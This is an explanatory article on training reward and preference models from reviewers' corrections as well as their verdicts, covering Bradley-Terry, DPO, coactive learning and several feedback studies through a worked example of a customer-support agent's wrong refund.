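# Collecting reviewers' corrections, not only verdicts, to train reward and preference models

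## Verdicts, corrections and the models trained on them

In machine learning, human feedback is the record people leave when they judge or change an AI system's work, and developers use it to train the system further. Most of it consists of verdicts, in which a reviewer approves, rejects or scores an output, or picks it over another. Some review tools also accept corrections, which are better outputs or steps that a person supplies in place of the system's own. Developers can use either kind of feedback to train the system directly or to train a reward model, a second model meant to score outputs as people would.

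Suppose a customer-support agent, built on a language model that can call software tools, is helping a customer who ordered two items for a total of $84.00. One of them, priced at $31.50, arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, reads the refund policy, calls the refund tool for $84.00 and sends a confirmation. The policy covers only the damaged item, so the agent has refunded $52.50 too much.

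One reviewer opens the case and clicks "reject". Another changes the amount to $31.50 and rewrites the message. Here is what each leaves in the database:

| Field | After the rejection | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's refund call | $84.00 | $84.00 |
| Agent's message | "We have refunded your order." | "We have refunded your order." |
| Verdict | reject | none (the change implies one) |
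| Corrected refund call | empty | $31.50 |
| Corrected message | empty | "We have refunded $31.50 for the damaged item." |

An engineer who finds the rejection a month later cannot tell whether the reviewer objected to the amount, to the wording, or to paying a refund at all.

### Kinds of verdict

A binary verdict (approve or reject, thumbs up or down) carries one bit of information. A score places one output on a scale, often from 1 to 5; the refund might earn a 2 because the agent found the right order. In a pairwise choice, the reviewer picks the better of two outputs for the same request. Lambert reports in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on learning from human feedback, that developers commonly train on relative judgments and keep scores as side information. A pairwise choice can also record how strongly the reviewer prefers one output. One early Anthropic interface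 offered eight levels, from a strong preference for one output to a strong preference for the other, but the developers reduced each answer to a winner and a loser before training a reward model on it.

The output a reviewer prefers can still be wrong. Suppose the other output on the screen offers no refund and sends the customer to the manufacturer. A reviewer may well pick the $84.00 refund, and the data will then list a wrong refund as "chosen". Lambert points out that "chosen" means only that the output was better than the alternatives shown.

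Reviewers can also mark the faulty part of an output without correcting it. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) had ten people, most of them translation students, mark the wrong words in machine translations, and found that marking took far less effort than correcting. Highlighting "$84.00" in the agent's message would be a verdict of this sort, since it locates the error but doesn't give the right number.

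### From a pair to a reward model

A pairwise choice yields a preference pair: two outputs for one request, one chosen and one rejected. To learn from thousands of these, a developer needs some rule that connects scores with choices. Nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each output a positive strength, and let the probability that a person prefers A to B be A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, which can be any number at all, the rule becomes

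```
P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))
                    = σ(r(A) − r(B))
```

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, notes, so a reward of 1.2 has no meaning on its own; only differences count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as the prevalent approach. It also leaves room for reviewers who contradict themselves, because it yields odds and not certainties.

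The reward model itself is usually a language model with one extra layer on top that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it so that the choices people actually made come out as probable. In practice, that means making the following quantity small on average over all the pairs:

```
reward model loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))
```

In the refund example, suppose someone prefers the $31.50 output to the $84.00 output, and the reward model, not yet trained on refunds, scores them 0.4 and 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so the model gives the person's choice a probability of σ(−0.8) = 0.31, and the loss, using natural logarithms, is −log 0.31 = 1.17. The slope of the loss is one minus that probability, or 0.69, and the training step raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected score in proportion to it. After more training, the scores might be 1.4 and 0.2, which gives a probability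 of 0.77, a loss of 0.26 and a slope of 0.23. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect on it.

A lone rejection does not fit this formula because there is no second output to subtract. There are methods for single-bit labels, such as Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which Lambert names in *Lecture 8*, but he says that almost everyone trains on pairs.

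### From a reward model to a better agent

The reward model is only a means of improving the policy. The policy is the agent seen as a rule that gives each possible output y a probability π(y|x), where x is the request and everything else in the agent's context. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual three-phase method for improving the policy.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the policy to imitate good outputs. The loss for an output y to a prompt x is −log π(y|x), the sum of the losses on each token of y, so training makes each token more probable given the text before it. The tuned policy then produces pairs of outputs, people choose between them, and a reward model learns from the choices. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the policy generates outputs, the reward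 model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only on outputs similar to those it learned from.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result. For any reward function, the best policy under that penalty is the starting policy with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the total is 1. Solve this for r, and the reward turns out to be β times the log of the ratio between the two policies, plus a term that depends only on the request. The extra term is very hard to compute. Fortunately the Bradley-Terry rule uses only differences between rewards for the same request, so the term cancels, and what remains is a loss that contains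 nothing but policies:

```
DPO loss = −log σ( β · log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ]
                 − β · log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )
```

- x is the request and its context
- y⁺ is the chosen output and y⁻ the rejected one
- π is the policy in training
- π₀ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting point (normally the model after SFT)
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly the reference policy holds the new one back
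- σ is the sigmoid, as before

As with the reward model, training minimizes the average over all pairs.

At the start π and π₀ are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the $31.50 output by 1 and lowers that of the $84.00 output by 3, the quantity inside σ becomes 0.1 × (1 + 3) = 0.4, which gives a probability of 0.60 and a loss of 0.51. The loss has fallen only modestly, although the odds of the smaller refund against the larger have grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. With a small β, the policy has to change a lot before the loss gets close to zero. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so, as Lambert warns in *Lecture 6*, it can shrink even while the chosen output becomes less probable, a particular risk when the two outputs are nearly the same.

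### Kinds of correction

In the standard procedure, the model generates both options in a pair. If the agent always refunds the whole order, reviewers can't choose the $31.50 refund because they never see it. A reviewer who types it in adds the missing option to the pair.

A correction always refers to something the system did or was about to do. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) represents a correction as a pair (ξ, Δξ), where ξ is the system's trajectory (the full sequence of what it did on the task) and Δξ is the change that turns it into the person's version, ξ + Δξ. A demonstration is only a person's trajectory. Somebody who processes a refund without having seen the agent's attempt has given a demonstration, and the database has no error to compare it with.

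Corrections vary in how much of the original they keep. In a full rewrite, the reviewer discards the agent's message and writes a new one. In a small edit, the reviewer keeps the message and replaces one sum with another. The reviewer can also edit a single step in the trajectory, here the refund call, changing its amount from 84.00 to 31.50. The earlier order lookup and policy reading can stay as they are, but the confirmation that followed can't, because the agent wrote it for the 84.00 refund.

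The remaining kind of correction happens live. An operator watching the agent sees that it is about to make the $84.00 call, stops it, and issues the right refund by hand. Stopping the agent is an intervention, and the refund that follows is the correction. What the agent would have done next is then partly guesswork. This is less of a problem with robots, which often plan a whole movement before they begin it. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, worked with 876 corrections from 120 people and could compare each one with the rest of the robot's planned path. In each resulting pair, the person's path is treated as better than the plan, but not necessarily as the best path. A language-model agent stopped mid-task may have no written plan to compare with the correction.

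All this material can be used with the losses above. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, record each case as a context, the system's response and the user's edited version. If the user could have changed the response but didn't, the two texts are identical, which counts as an "empty edit". When the user does make changes, the edited text can be a target for SFT, and the edited text and the original form a preference pair for a reward model or for DPO. The policy can also be trained to reduce the edit distance between the two texts, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. Edit distance is a crude measure of harm, though. Changing 84.00 to 31.50 takes three character substitutions, and a harmless change to the greeting could easily take more.

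These pairs also differ from ordinary ones because only one of the two texts comes from the policy, as Misra and colleagues stress. The usual theory assumes that both do, and the difference affects both the mathematical guarantees and the results in practice.

### Two histories

Comparisons became the standard in RLHF largely because people can often tell which of two answers is better when they could not have produced either. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) set out the approach for agents in general. A person compares short segments of an agent's behavior, and the agent tries to produce behavior the person would prefer while asking as few questions as possible. Language-model developers then applied the approach to summaries, stories and dialogue.

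Researchers in machine translation and robotics had been training systems on corrections for years by then. Professional translators often correct a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch, and Karimova, Simianer and Riezler (2017), in *A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits*, cite systems that learned from such corrections as early as 2004. In their study, 29 translation students corrected a system's translations of patent texts, and the system updated itself on each corrected sentence before translating the next. The students needed about 12 fewer keystrokes and clicks per sentence than the 73 they needed with a system that did not learn, but they did not save a significant amount of time.

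Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, let users correct a robot's planned movement by shifting one point on it, for instance when the arm was about to carry a knife too close to a flower. Their algorithm used the correction only to learn that the new path should score higher than the old one, which is the same information a preference pair gives. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lists related work, including robots that use a push on the arm as evidence of what the person wants.

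### The data flywheel

Companies that collect feedback from a working system usually hope to set up a data flywheel, a loop in which using the system produces data that improve it, and the improved system produces more data. People need not take part in every cycle. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that operates graphical interfaces. In each cycle, the newest model generates trajectories, which the developers filter and use for further training.

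*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer support system at Airbnb that uses support workers' feedback to retrain its models. In more than 5,000 cases, forty workers chose between two suggested replies, recorded whether they had used one and why, rated the documents behind the suggestions, and pointed out missing documents. Retraining, which had previously taken three months, now took weeks. The helpfulness score of the replies rose from 0.658 to 0.713. A model trained on the company's older, offline annotations reached 0.691, so more than half of the gain was available without live feedback.

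NVIDIA uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to improve an internal assistant that serves over 30,000 employees. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) gathered 495 thumbs-down cases in three months. Users seldom explained their ratings, so the engineers had to work out what had gone wrong in each case. They traced 26 cases to a component that had sent the question to the wrong specialist model.

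## What a correction tells a learner that a verdict does not

A thumbs-down, like those NVIDIA collected, rules out one answer and leaves every other answer standing. Information theory offers a way to measure how much that leaves open. Its unit is the bit, the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. When the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty (or entropy) in bits is

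```
H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ
```

An approve-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only if approval and rejection are equally likely. If reviewers approve 95% of the agent's refunds, the average verdict carries 0.29 bits.

A corrected amount can give the learner (the model being trained) far more information than a verdict, but how much more depends on the information the learner already has. If all 8,401 amounts from $0.00 to $84.00 are equally likely, identifying the right one provides about 13 bits, while rejecting $84.00 rules out only one amount. A sensible learner would use the two prices on the order to narrow the plausible refunds to perhaps $0, $31.50, $52.50 and $84.00, and identifying one of those four provides only two bits.

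### The refund, worked through

Suppose the reviewer wants one of three things, and the learner starts by giving each a probability of 1/3. After the reviewer gives feedback, the learner applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each probability by how likely that feedback would be if the reviewer wanted that thing, then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

| What the reviewer wants | Before | After "reject" | Probability of the edit to $31.50 | After the edit |
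|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund the damaged item only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No refund without a photo | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refund the damaged item and add a voucher | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Uncertainty in bits | 1.58 | 1.58 | | 0.92 |

(The last two columns match only because the three probabilities of the edit happen to add up to 1.)

All three reviewers would reject the $84.00 refund equally often, so the rejection doesn't distinguish them. It is evidence against a fourth hypothesis, not in the table, that a full refund was fine. The edit raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.8. If a second reviewer independently makes the same edit, that probability rises to 0.97 and the uncertainty falls to 0.23 bits.

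Rejections can separate the hypotheses a little when some reviewers are more likely to reject than others. Suppose a reviewer who wants a voucher rejects a generous refund with probability 0.3, while the other two reject it with probability 0.9. One rejection then lowers the probability of the voucher hypothesis to 0.14 and the uncertainty to 1.45 bits, a much smaller reduction than the edit achieves.

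The gap widens when an agent can go wrong at several steps. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, consider a task of L steps with |S| options at each, where only one sequence is right. They calculate how the difficulty of learning grows under four kinds of feedback. Their measure, the transfer eluder dimension, is roughly the longest run of attempts in which each one can still have a reward that the earlier feedback left unsettled. The refund agent takes four steps, from the order lookup to the confirmation message. With ten options at each step, and ignoring constant factors, the formulas give:

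| Feedback | Growth | Four steps, ten options each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are right | \|S\|^L | 10,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | \|S\| · L | 40 |
| The right version of the first wrong step | L | 4 |
| The whole correct sequence | constant | 1 |

Most of the reduction comes from locating the error, which a reviewer can do by marking the refund call without correcting it. Supplying the right call then reduces the 40 to 4. The model is simplified, since a real task rarely has a single correct sequence. A confirmation message, for example, can be worded in many acceptable ways.

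### Feedback as a choice among options

The values 0.8 and 0.1 in the refund example were assumptions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general recipe for deriving such numbers, which treats every kind of feedback as a choice. A person picks an option c from a set of options C. A grounding function ψ maps each option to the behavior it stands for. For an edit, that means working out the rest of the run after the change, so the $31.50 refund call comes with a confirmation of $31.50. People tend to pick options whose behavior has a high reward r, but not without fail:

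```
P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))
```

The sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β (unrelated to the β in DPO) measures how reliably the person picks the better option; when β is zero, the choice is random. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry rule. The learner then uses Bayes' rule, as above, to update the probability of each reward function.

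Jeon and colleagues interpret approval as a preference for what the system did, and rejection as a preference for what the person had expected, which the learner may never observe. On this interpretation, a rejection gives the learner only one side of a comparison, and a correction supplies the other.

There are two ways to interpret that correction. On the narrow reading, the reviewer chose between the original output and the edited one. On the wide reading, the reviewer chose from all possible edits. To see the difference, take two equally likely hypotheses: that only the damaged item qualifies for a refund, and that the reviewer wants to pay out as little as possible. The scores below are illustrative, with β = 1.

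| Refund | Score if only the damaged item qualifies | Score if cheaper is always better |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 3 |
| $31.50 | 3 | 2 |
| $52.50 | 0 | 1 |
| $84.00 | 0 | 0 |

Under the narrow reading, the edit to $31.50 has a probability of 0.95 if the first hypothesis is true and 0.88 if the second is, because $31.50 is better than $84.00 under both hypotheses. The edit therefore raises the probability of the first hypothesis only from 0.50 to 0.52. Under the wide reading, the edit's probabilities are 0.87 and 0.24, because a reviewer who only wanted to save money could have typed $0. The probability of the first hypothesis then rises from 0.50 to 0.79.

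A correction gives information only about the ways the available options differ. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot has to get past a rug to reach a goal. Correcting its path taught it about the rug but nothing about the goal, because every available correction ended at the goal. Similarly, if reviewers can change only the refund amount, their corrections give no evidence about the tone of the message. Jeon and colleagues also point out that when people can choose how to give feedback, their choice is itself evidence. A reviewer who could have made edits but only rejected the response might have wanted no refund, or might have been in a hurry.

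### When the learner assumes the wrong options

The wide reading requires a list of the options the reviewer had, which the learner often has to guess. Suppose the review screen has a field for the amount but none for a voucher. A reviewer who wants to add a voucher can only change the amount to $31.50, so the probability of that edit under the voucher hypothesis should be 0.8, not 0.1. The learner should then assign probabilities of 0.47 to the damaged item only, 0.47 to the voucher and 0.06 to the photo. A learner that wrongly assumes there is a voucher field assigns 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 instead, as though the reviewer had considered a voucher and decided against it.

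Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give a similar example. A shopper notices only the more expensive of two packets of peanuts and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets concludes that the shopper likes paying more for fewer peanuts. To measure the effect of such mistakes, Freedman and colleagues simulated people showing a robot a route across a small grid with patches of lava. They varied which routes the person could choose from and which routes the robot assumed were available. They measured regret, here the reward lost compared with a robot that assumed the correct set of routes.

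When the robot's list contained all the person's routes plus a better one, the mean regret was 0.228. When each list contained routes missing from the other, and only the robot's list had the best route, the mean regret was 2.059. The median was zero in every condition, so a few cases with very high regret account for that average. In the worst cases, the person's route was the worst on the robot's list, and the robot inferred that the person wanted a long walk through lava, the opposite of what they wanted.

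Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward a large assumed list of options. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the reverse. In their example, a user steering a robot arm with a joystick can't carry a cup of coffee without spilling at least three quarters of it. A robot that assumes the user could have made any movement concludes that the user wants to spill coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, for a person who always picks the best available option, overestimating the options can make the robot completely confident in the wrong reward, while underestimating them at worst teaches it nothing.

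The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, a large list did no harm on average when the person could also take the best route (mean regret was −0.04, slightly better than with the right list). Jonnavittula and Losey consider people who could not produce the best option. Reviewers are in that position when the screen lacks the necessary field or they have never read the refund policy. The narrow reading is therefore the safer default, though the model learns less from it. A company that builds its own review screen has an advantage over the robot because it can look up which fields the screen offered.

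A wrong list of options is one kind of error in a model of the person. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a tiny, maliciously constructed bias in the model can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

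### Coactive learning

Busy reviewers may fix the amount and leave a clumsy message as it is. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, developed a theory for partial improvements of this kind. In round t, the system receives a context xₜ and presents an output yₜ. The user returns ȳₜ, which is somewhat better but usually not the best possible output, y*ₜ. The learner never sees the user's utility U as a number. The theory assumes only that

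```
U(xₜ, ȳₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ) ≥ α · [U(xₜ, y*ₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ)] − ξₜ
```

Here α (0 < α ≤ 1) is the share of the possible improvement that the user makes. The slack ξₜ covers rounds in which the user improves the output by less than that share or makes it worse. If the agent's original work on the refund is worth 0.2, the best possible work 1.0 and the reviewer's edited version 0.6, the reviewer has made half the possible improvement, so α = 0.5 holds with no slack.

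Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that utility is a weighted sum of features of the output, φ(x, y), with unknown true weights w*. Their algorithm keeps its own estimate of the weights, presents the output with the highest estimated utility, and after each correction adds φ(xₜ, ȳₜ) − φ(xₜ, yₜ) to the estimate. Regret in this setting is the gap in utility between the best output and the one presented. They prove that after T rounds

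```
average regret ≤ (1 / (αT)) · Σ ξₜ + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)
```

where R is the maximum length of the feature vector φ and ‖w*‖ is the length of w*.

The proof first bounds the length of the learned weight vector. The system always presents the output that its current weights score highest, so each correction can lengthen the vector only by a limited amount, and after T rounds its length is at most 2R√T. The total improvement that users have supplied equals the dot product of this vector and the true weights, so it can't grow faster than √T either, and the average improvement per round must shrink. Apart from slack, users always supply at least a share α of the possible improvement, so the average gap to the best output must shrink too.

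The bound weakens as corrections close less of the gap. With no slack, reviewers who close half the gap need four times as many rounds to reach the same guarantee as reviewers who always write the best output, and reviewers who close a tenth of it need a hundred times as many. Persistent errors keep the bound above zero however many corrections come in. If the slack averages 0.05 and α is 0.5, the first term stays at 0.1. In general, no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate. Jain and colleagues proved a similar bound for their robot, assuming only that corrections are informative on average.

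The assumption is plausible for at least some real behavior. Shivaswamy and Joachims took the web searches of 16 students and moved the results the students clicked to the top. The new order was better for about 60% of the queries and worse for about 10%, judged by human assessors' rankings.

The longer account, *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015), contrasts this setting with "dueling bandits", where the algorithm picks both options and the user only says which is better. RLHF usually works like that. The difference matters for a language model because somebody has to find the good outputs among an astronomical number of possible ones. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extends the bound to any model that learns from pairs. The second term becomes the model's accumulated loss on the pairs, divided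 by αT, and there is no advance guarantee that this will be small for a neural network.

Tucker and colleagues tested the idea with a stronger model acting as the user. The learner did better when trained on that model's modest improvements than on choices between two of the learner's own outputs. In a small experiment, it still learned when about 40% of the pairs favored the worse output. The experimenters added many of those errors at random, so reviewers who all misread the refund policy in the same way would be a harder test.

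### Whether the learner can use the information

The worked example treated the edit as evidence about what the reviewer wants, but training methods don't necessarily do the same. If the reviewer corrects the amount but leaves a rude message, a model trained to imitate the edited version learns the rudeness along with the $31.50. As Misra and colleagues point out, the edited version is still preferred to the original, so a preference method avoids endorsing everything the reviewer left unchanged.

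The number of bits also doesn't predict how well training will go. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* estimates that policy-gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, yield roughly one bit per episode. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) examines why such training still works even though a single success-or-failure signal may follow hundreds of thousands of tokens. Part of the reason must be that computers can check mathematical answers or run software tests in enormous numbers. Human reviewers can't supply verdicts on that scale, so the bits in each verdict matter more to a review team. Many of the bits in a rewritten message are also irrelevant, because they record the reviewer's taste in greetings rather than anything about refunds.

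Developers can lose useful information by reducing a correction to a verdict. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık criticizes robot-learning methods that give every human intervention the same penalty, because they discard how the person corrected the robot and what the person wanted. However, *Implicit User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, a study of two collections of chatbot conversations, describes one kind of free-form feedback, users' follow-up messages, as informative about the users but noisy as a training signal.

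Xu and colleagues' guarantees require that the learner can tell which hypotheses a piece of feedback contradicts. They also compared two ways of using the same written feedback, which they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet after each move in the games Battleship and Minesweeper. In one, the model reasoned to a single hypothesis and acted on it. In the other, it generated several hypotheses consistent with the feedback, scored the best move for each against all of them, and used the scores to choose a move. The second method earned more reward in both games.

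## Choosing what to ask the reviewer for

The designer of the refund agent's review screen has to decide what to ask reviewers for. Reviewers could choose between two outputs, or mark "$84.00" as wrong and tick a reason such as "contradicts the refund policy". They could write a critique explaining that the policy covers only the damaged item, or rewrite the refund call and the message themselves. A model can also do the rewriting, using the reviewer's marks or critique as instructions.

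A rewrite gives the model being trained more information than a choice does, but it takes the reviewer more time and skill. The extra time and skill required depend heavily on the task.

### How long reviewing takes

In the translation study by Kreutzer and colleagues, participants took about five times as long to correct a sentence as to mark its wrong words. When they could pick either method, they marked 62% of the sentences. They usually chose to correct because words were missing or out of order, which marks can't show. Participants also agreed more about how much of a sentence was wrong when correcting (0.54) than when marking (0.20), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But training on either kind of data improved the translation system by a comparable amount.

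Marking adds much less time when the reviewer already has a lot to read. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed people who compared two long answers to a difficult question about a document. Just choosing an answer took 419 seconds per pair. Marking the good and bad passages in both answers, ticking reasons for each mark and then choosing took 455 seconds, 9% more.

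Spoken reasons take more work to collect than tick-box answers. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators chose between chatbot replies and later explained their choices aloud while watching a replay of their session, so they had to go over the same work twice. Tick boxes on the review screen avoid the second pass, though they can't capture everything a person might say.

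A reviewer can make several judgments from one reading. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), annotators watched pairs of robot videos and compared them on several criteria. For some tasks, they named the criteria themselves. Each label took less time on average than a single overall choice. As the robot got better at folding shorts, the annotators paid less attention to the overall fold and more to wrinkles and alignment, without anyone having to redefine the task.

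None of these studies covers a case quite like the refund. A reviewer who rejects $84.00 for the right reason has already looked up the policy and the price of the damaged item, so typing $31.50 takes only a few more seconds. Rewriting a long message would take much longer.

### Verdicts and corrections for a chatbot

*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) was an early study that directly compared several forms of feedback. Paid crowdworkers held more than 14,000 conversations with chatbots, most of which could search the internet. They marked each reply as satisfactory or not. If it wasn't, they described the problem in their own words, picked a cause from a list and, depending on the cause, supplied a better search query, the relevant passage from the search results or a better reply.

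The researchers then trained two chatbots on different parts of this feedback. New conversations gave the following shares of good replies:

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Written comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Verdicts, with the best method tested | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to individual steps, such as the search | 42.0% | 56.7% |
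| Corrections to individual steps, plus verdicts | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Corrected replies helped BlenderBot 2, the weaker chatbot, more than verdicts did, but helped SeeKeR less. However, the first-round training set had verdicts on 38,523 replies and only 6,601 corrected replies. The training methods also differed, so the table doesn't measure the value of one correction relative to one verdict. The results are still a good reason to collect both, since the combination performed best for each chatbot.

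Corrections to individual steps were particularly useful for SeeKeR because it has separate stages for searching, picking out relevant knowledge and replying. If the search failed, a reviewer's better query could train that stage. The refund agent's lookup, refund call and message are also separate steps.

Xu and colleagues warn that their crowdworkers were paid to give feedback, whereas ordinary users might stop using a chatbot that kept asking them for better search queries.

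### Marked passages, rewritten by a model

The crowdworkers had to write the better replies themselves, whereas CH-Wang and colleagues asked people only to point out what was wrong and had the model do the rewriting.

Their questions were about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote two answers to each question. Four annotators marked the passages they liked or disliked and chose reasons from a list of 39 that the researchers had drawn up after a pilot study. The dataset has 277 annotated responses with 1,303 disliked passages, an average of 4.7 per response, but only 145 liked ones.

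The same small model then revised each response from left to right, one disliked passage at a time. A response with four disliked passages becomes a chain of five versions, and each revision forms a preference pair with the version before it. An automatic check based on edit distance discarded chains in which the model had changed several things in one step.

To compare ways of using this material, the researchers trained the model on different sets of pairs. Human judges then made 263 comparisons between the trained models' answers to 40 new questions, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, a scale best known from chess. Elo is the Bradley-Terry rule with different units:

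```
P(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ) / 400))
```

R is a model's rating. The intervals below are 95% confidence intervals for the difference between each model's rating and the best model's, not for the rating itself.

| Training data | Elo, human judges | Interval for the difference from the best |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
| SFT on the full rewrites | 1377 | −310 to −70 |
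| Plain choices between two responses | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Original and first edit | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Original and full rewrite | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Stepwise edits, cut to 277 pairs | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| All 1,303 stepwise edits | 1634 | best |

The 169-point gap between stepwise edits and plain choices means that the model trained on stepwise edits should win about 73% of comparisons between the two, though the interval runs from 51% to 81%. Human judges did not reliably separate the four kinds of edited pairs, as all their intervals include zero. An automatic judge, with 2,898 comparisons on 138 questions, rated the model trained on first edits clearly below the best one (1435 against 1629) but still found no reliable difference between full rewrites and stepwise edits.

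The plain-choice model was also the only preference-trained model without a prior SFT stage. The others started from the model tuned on full rewrites, which people don't produce when they only choose. SFT alone had no visible effect on the rating (1377 against 1383), so the missing stage probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but SFT might still have made the later preference training more effective. The loss functions differed too. The researchers picked the best one for each kind of pair, and ordinary DPO sometimes broke down on stepwise edits.

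A more serious gap is that no condition had the model revise its responses without human marks. Some of the improvement may come from revision itself, and the experiment doesn't show how much. CH-Wang and colleagues also say they don't know whether the method would improve frontier models, which have less to gain from fixing the faults of an eight-billion-parameter model.

The annotators seldom marked the same passages or ticked the same reasons, and they agreed only moderately on which of two responses was better. The researchers interpret this to mean that people noticed different faults rather than actively disagreed. That seems plausible, since nobody asked them to find every fault, but it also means that one reviewer's marks are a poor record of a response's faults.

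Marking yields far more pairs for the reviewer's time. A plain choice yields one pair in 419 seconds, while a marked pair of responses yields about 10.4 in 455 seconds (the choice plus 4.7 edits to each response). CH-Wang and colleagues caution against simply counting pairs, and their own results support this, since cutting the stepwise edits from 1,303 pairs to 277 lowered the human rating by only 14 points.

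### Written critiques

A critique can explain a fault that no list of reasons includes. The largest public collection of critiques is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for which more than 7,000 annotators wrote critiques of 50 to 250 words on 81,642 responses. Three to five people assessed each response, and the researchers kept the three critiques whose overall judgments agreed most. Annotators who critiqued scientific answers needed a relevant degree, and those who critiqued code needed a comparable background, such as work in software engineering.

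Other annotators then edited 14,461 responses to follow the critiques. The researchers excluded responses that most critics had found perfect, which needed no edits, and those that most had found unhelpful, which would have needed a complete rewrite. Many early editors ignored the critiques and changed what they personally disliked. Their edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, whereas the later, acceptable edits lengthened them by 33, and the researchers note that deleting text takes less work than writing it.

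They used this data to train one model to write critiques and another to edit responses based on them. They tested the pair on Arena Hard, an automatically graded benchmark of difficult requests. Revising the answers of NVIDIA's own Llama-based model raised its score from 85.0 to 87.0, and revising those of Llama 3.3 70B raised its score from 62.4 to 74.8.

They also trained an editing model without critiques, which allows a fairer test of what the critiques add. On Arena Hard, it scored 84.5, against 86.4 for the equivalent model with critiques and 85.0 for the unedited answers. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of easier requests, the model without critiques did better, scoring 67.4 against 64.4. The Arena Hard differences are small compared with confidence intervals of about 1.5 points either way, but the pattern makes sense because a critique has little to add when the fault is obvious.

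With many drafts, critiques and edits per request, the system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard. A small human evaluation was less decisive. In 44 usable comparisons with the original model, the revised answer was better in 16, about the same in 21 and worse in 7. If the original and revised answers were equally good, wins and losses would split at least this unevenly about 9% of the time.

Many of the same NVIDIA researchers collected choices for the same requests and responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 pairs of responses, each with several people's choices and a justification of one or two sentences. Reward models trained on the choices scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of whether a reward model can pick the better response, about ten percentage points above earlier models. The two projects tested their data differently, so we can't tell from their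 results which data would improve a system more per hour of reviewing.

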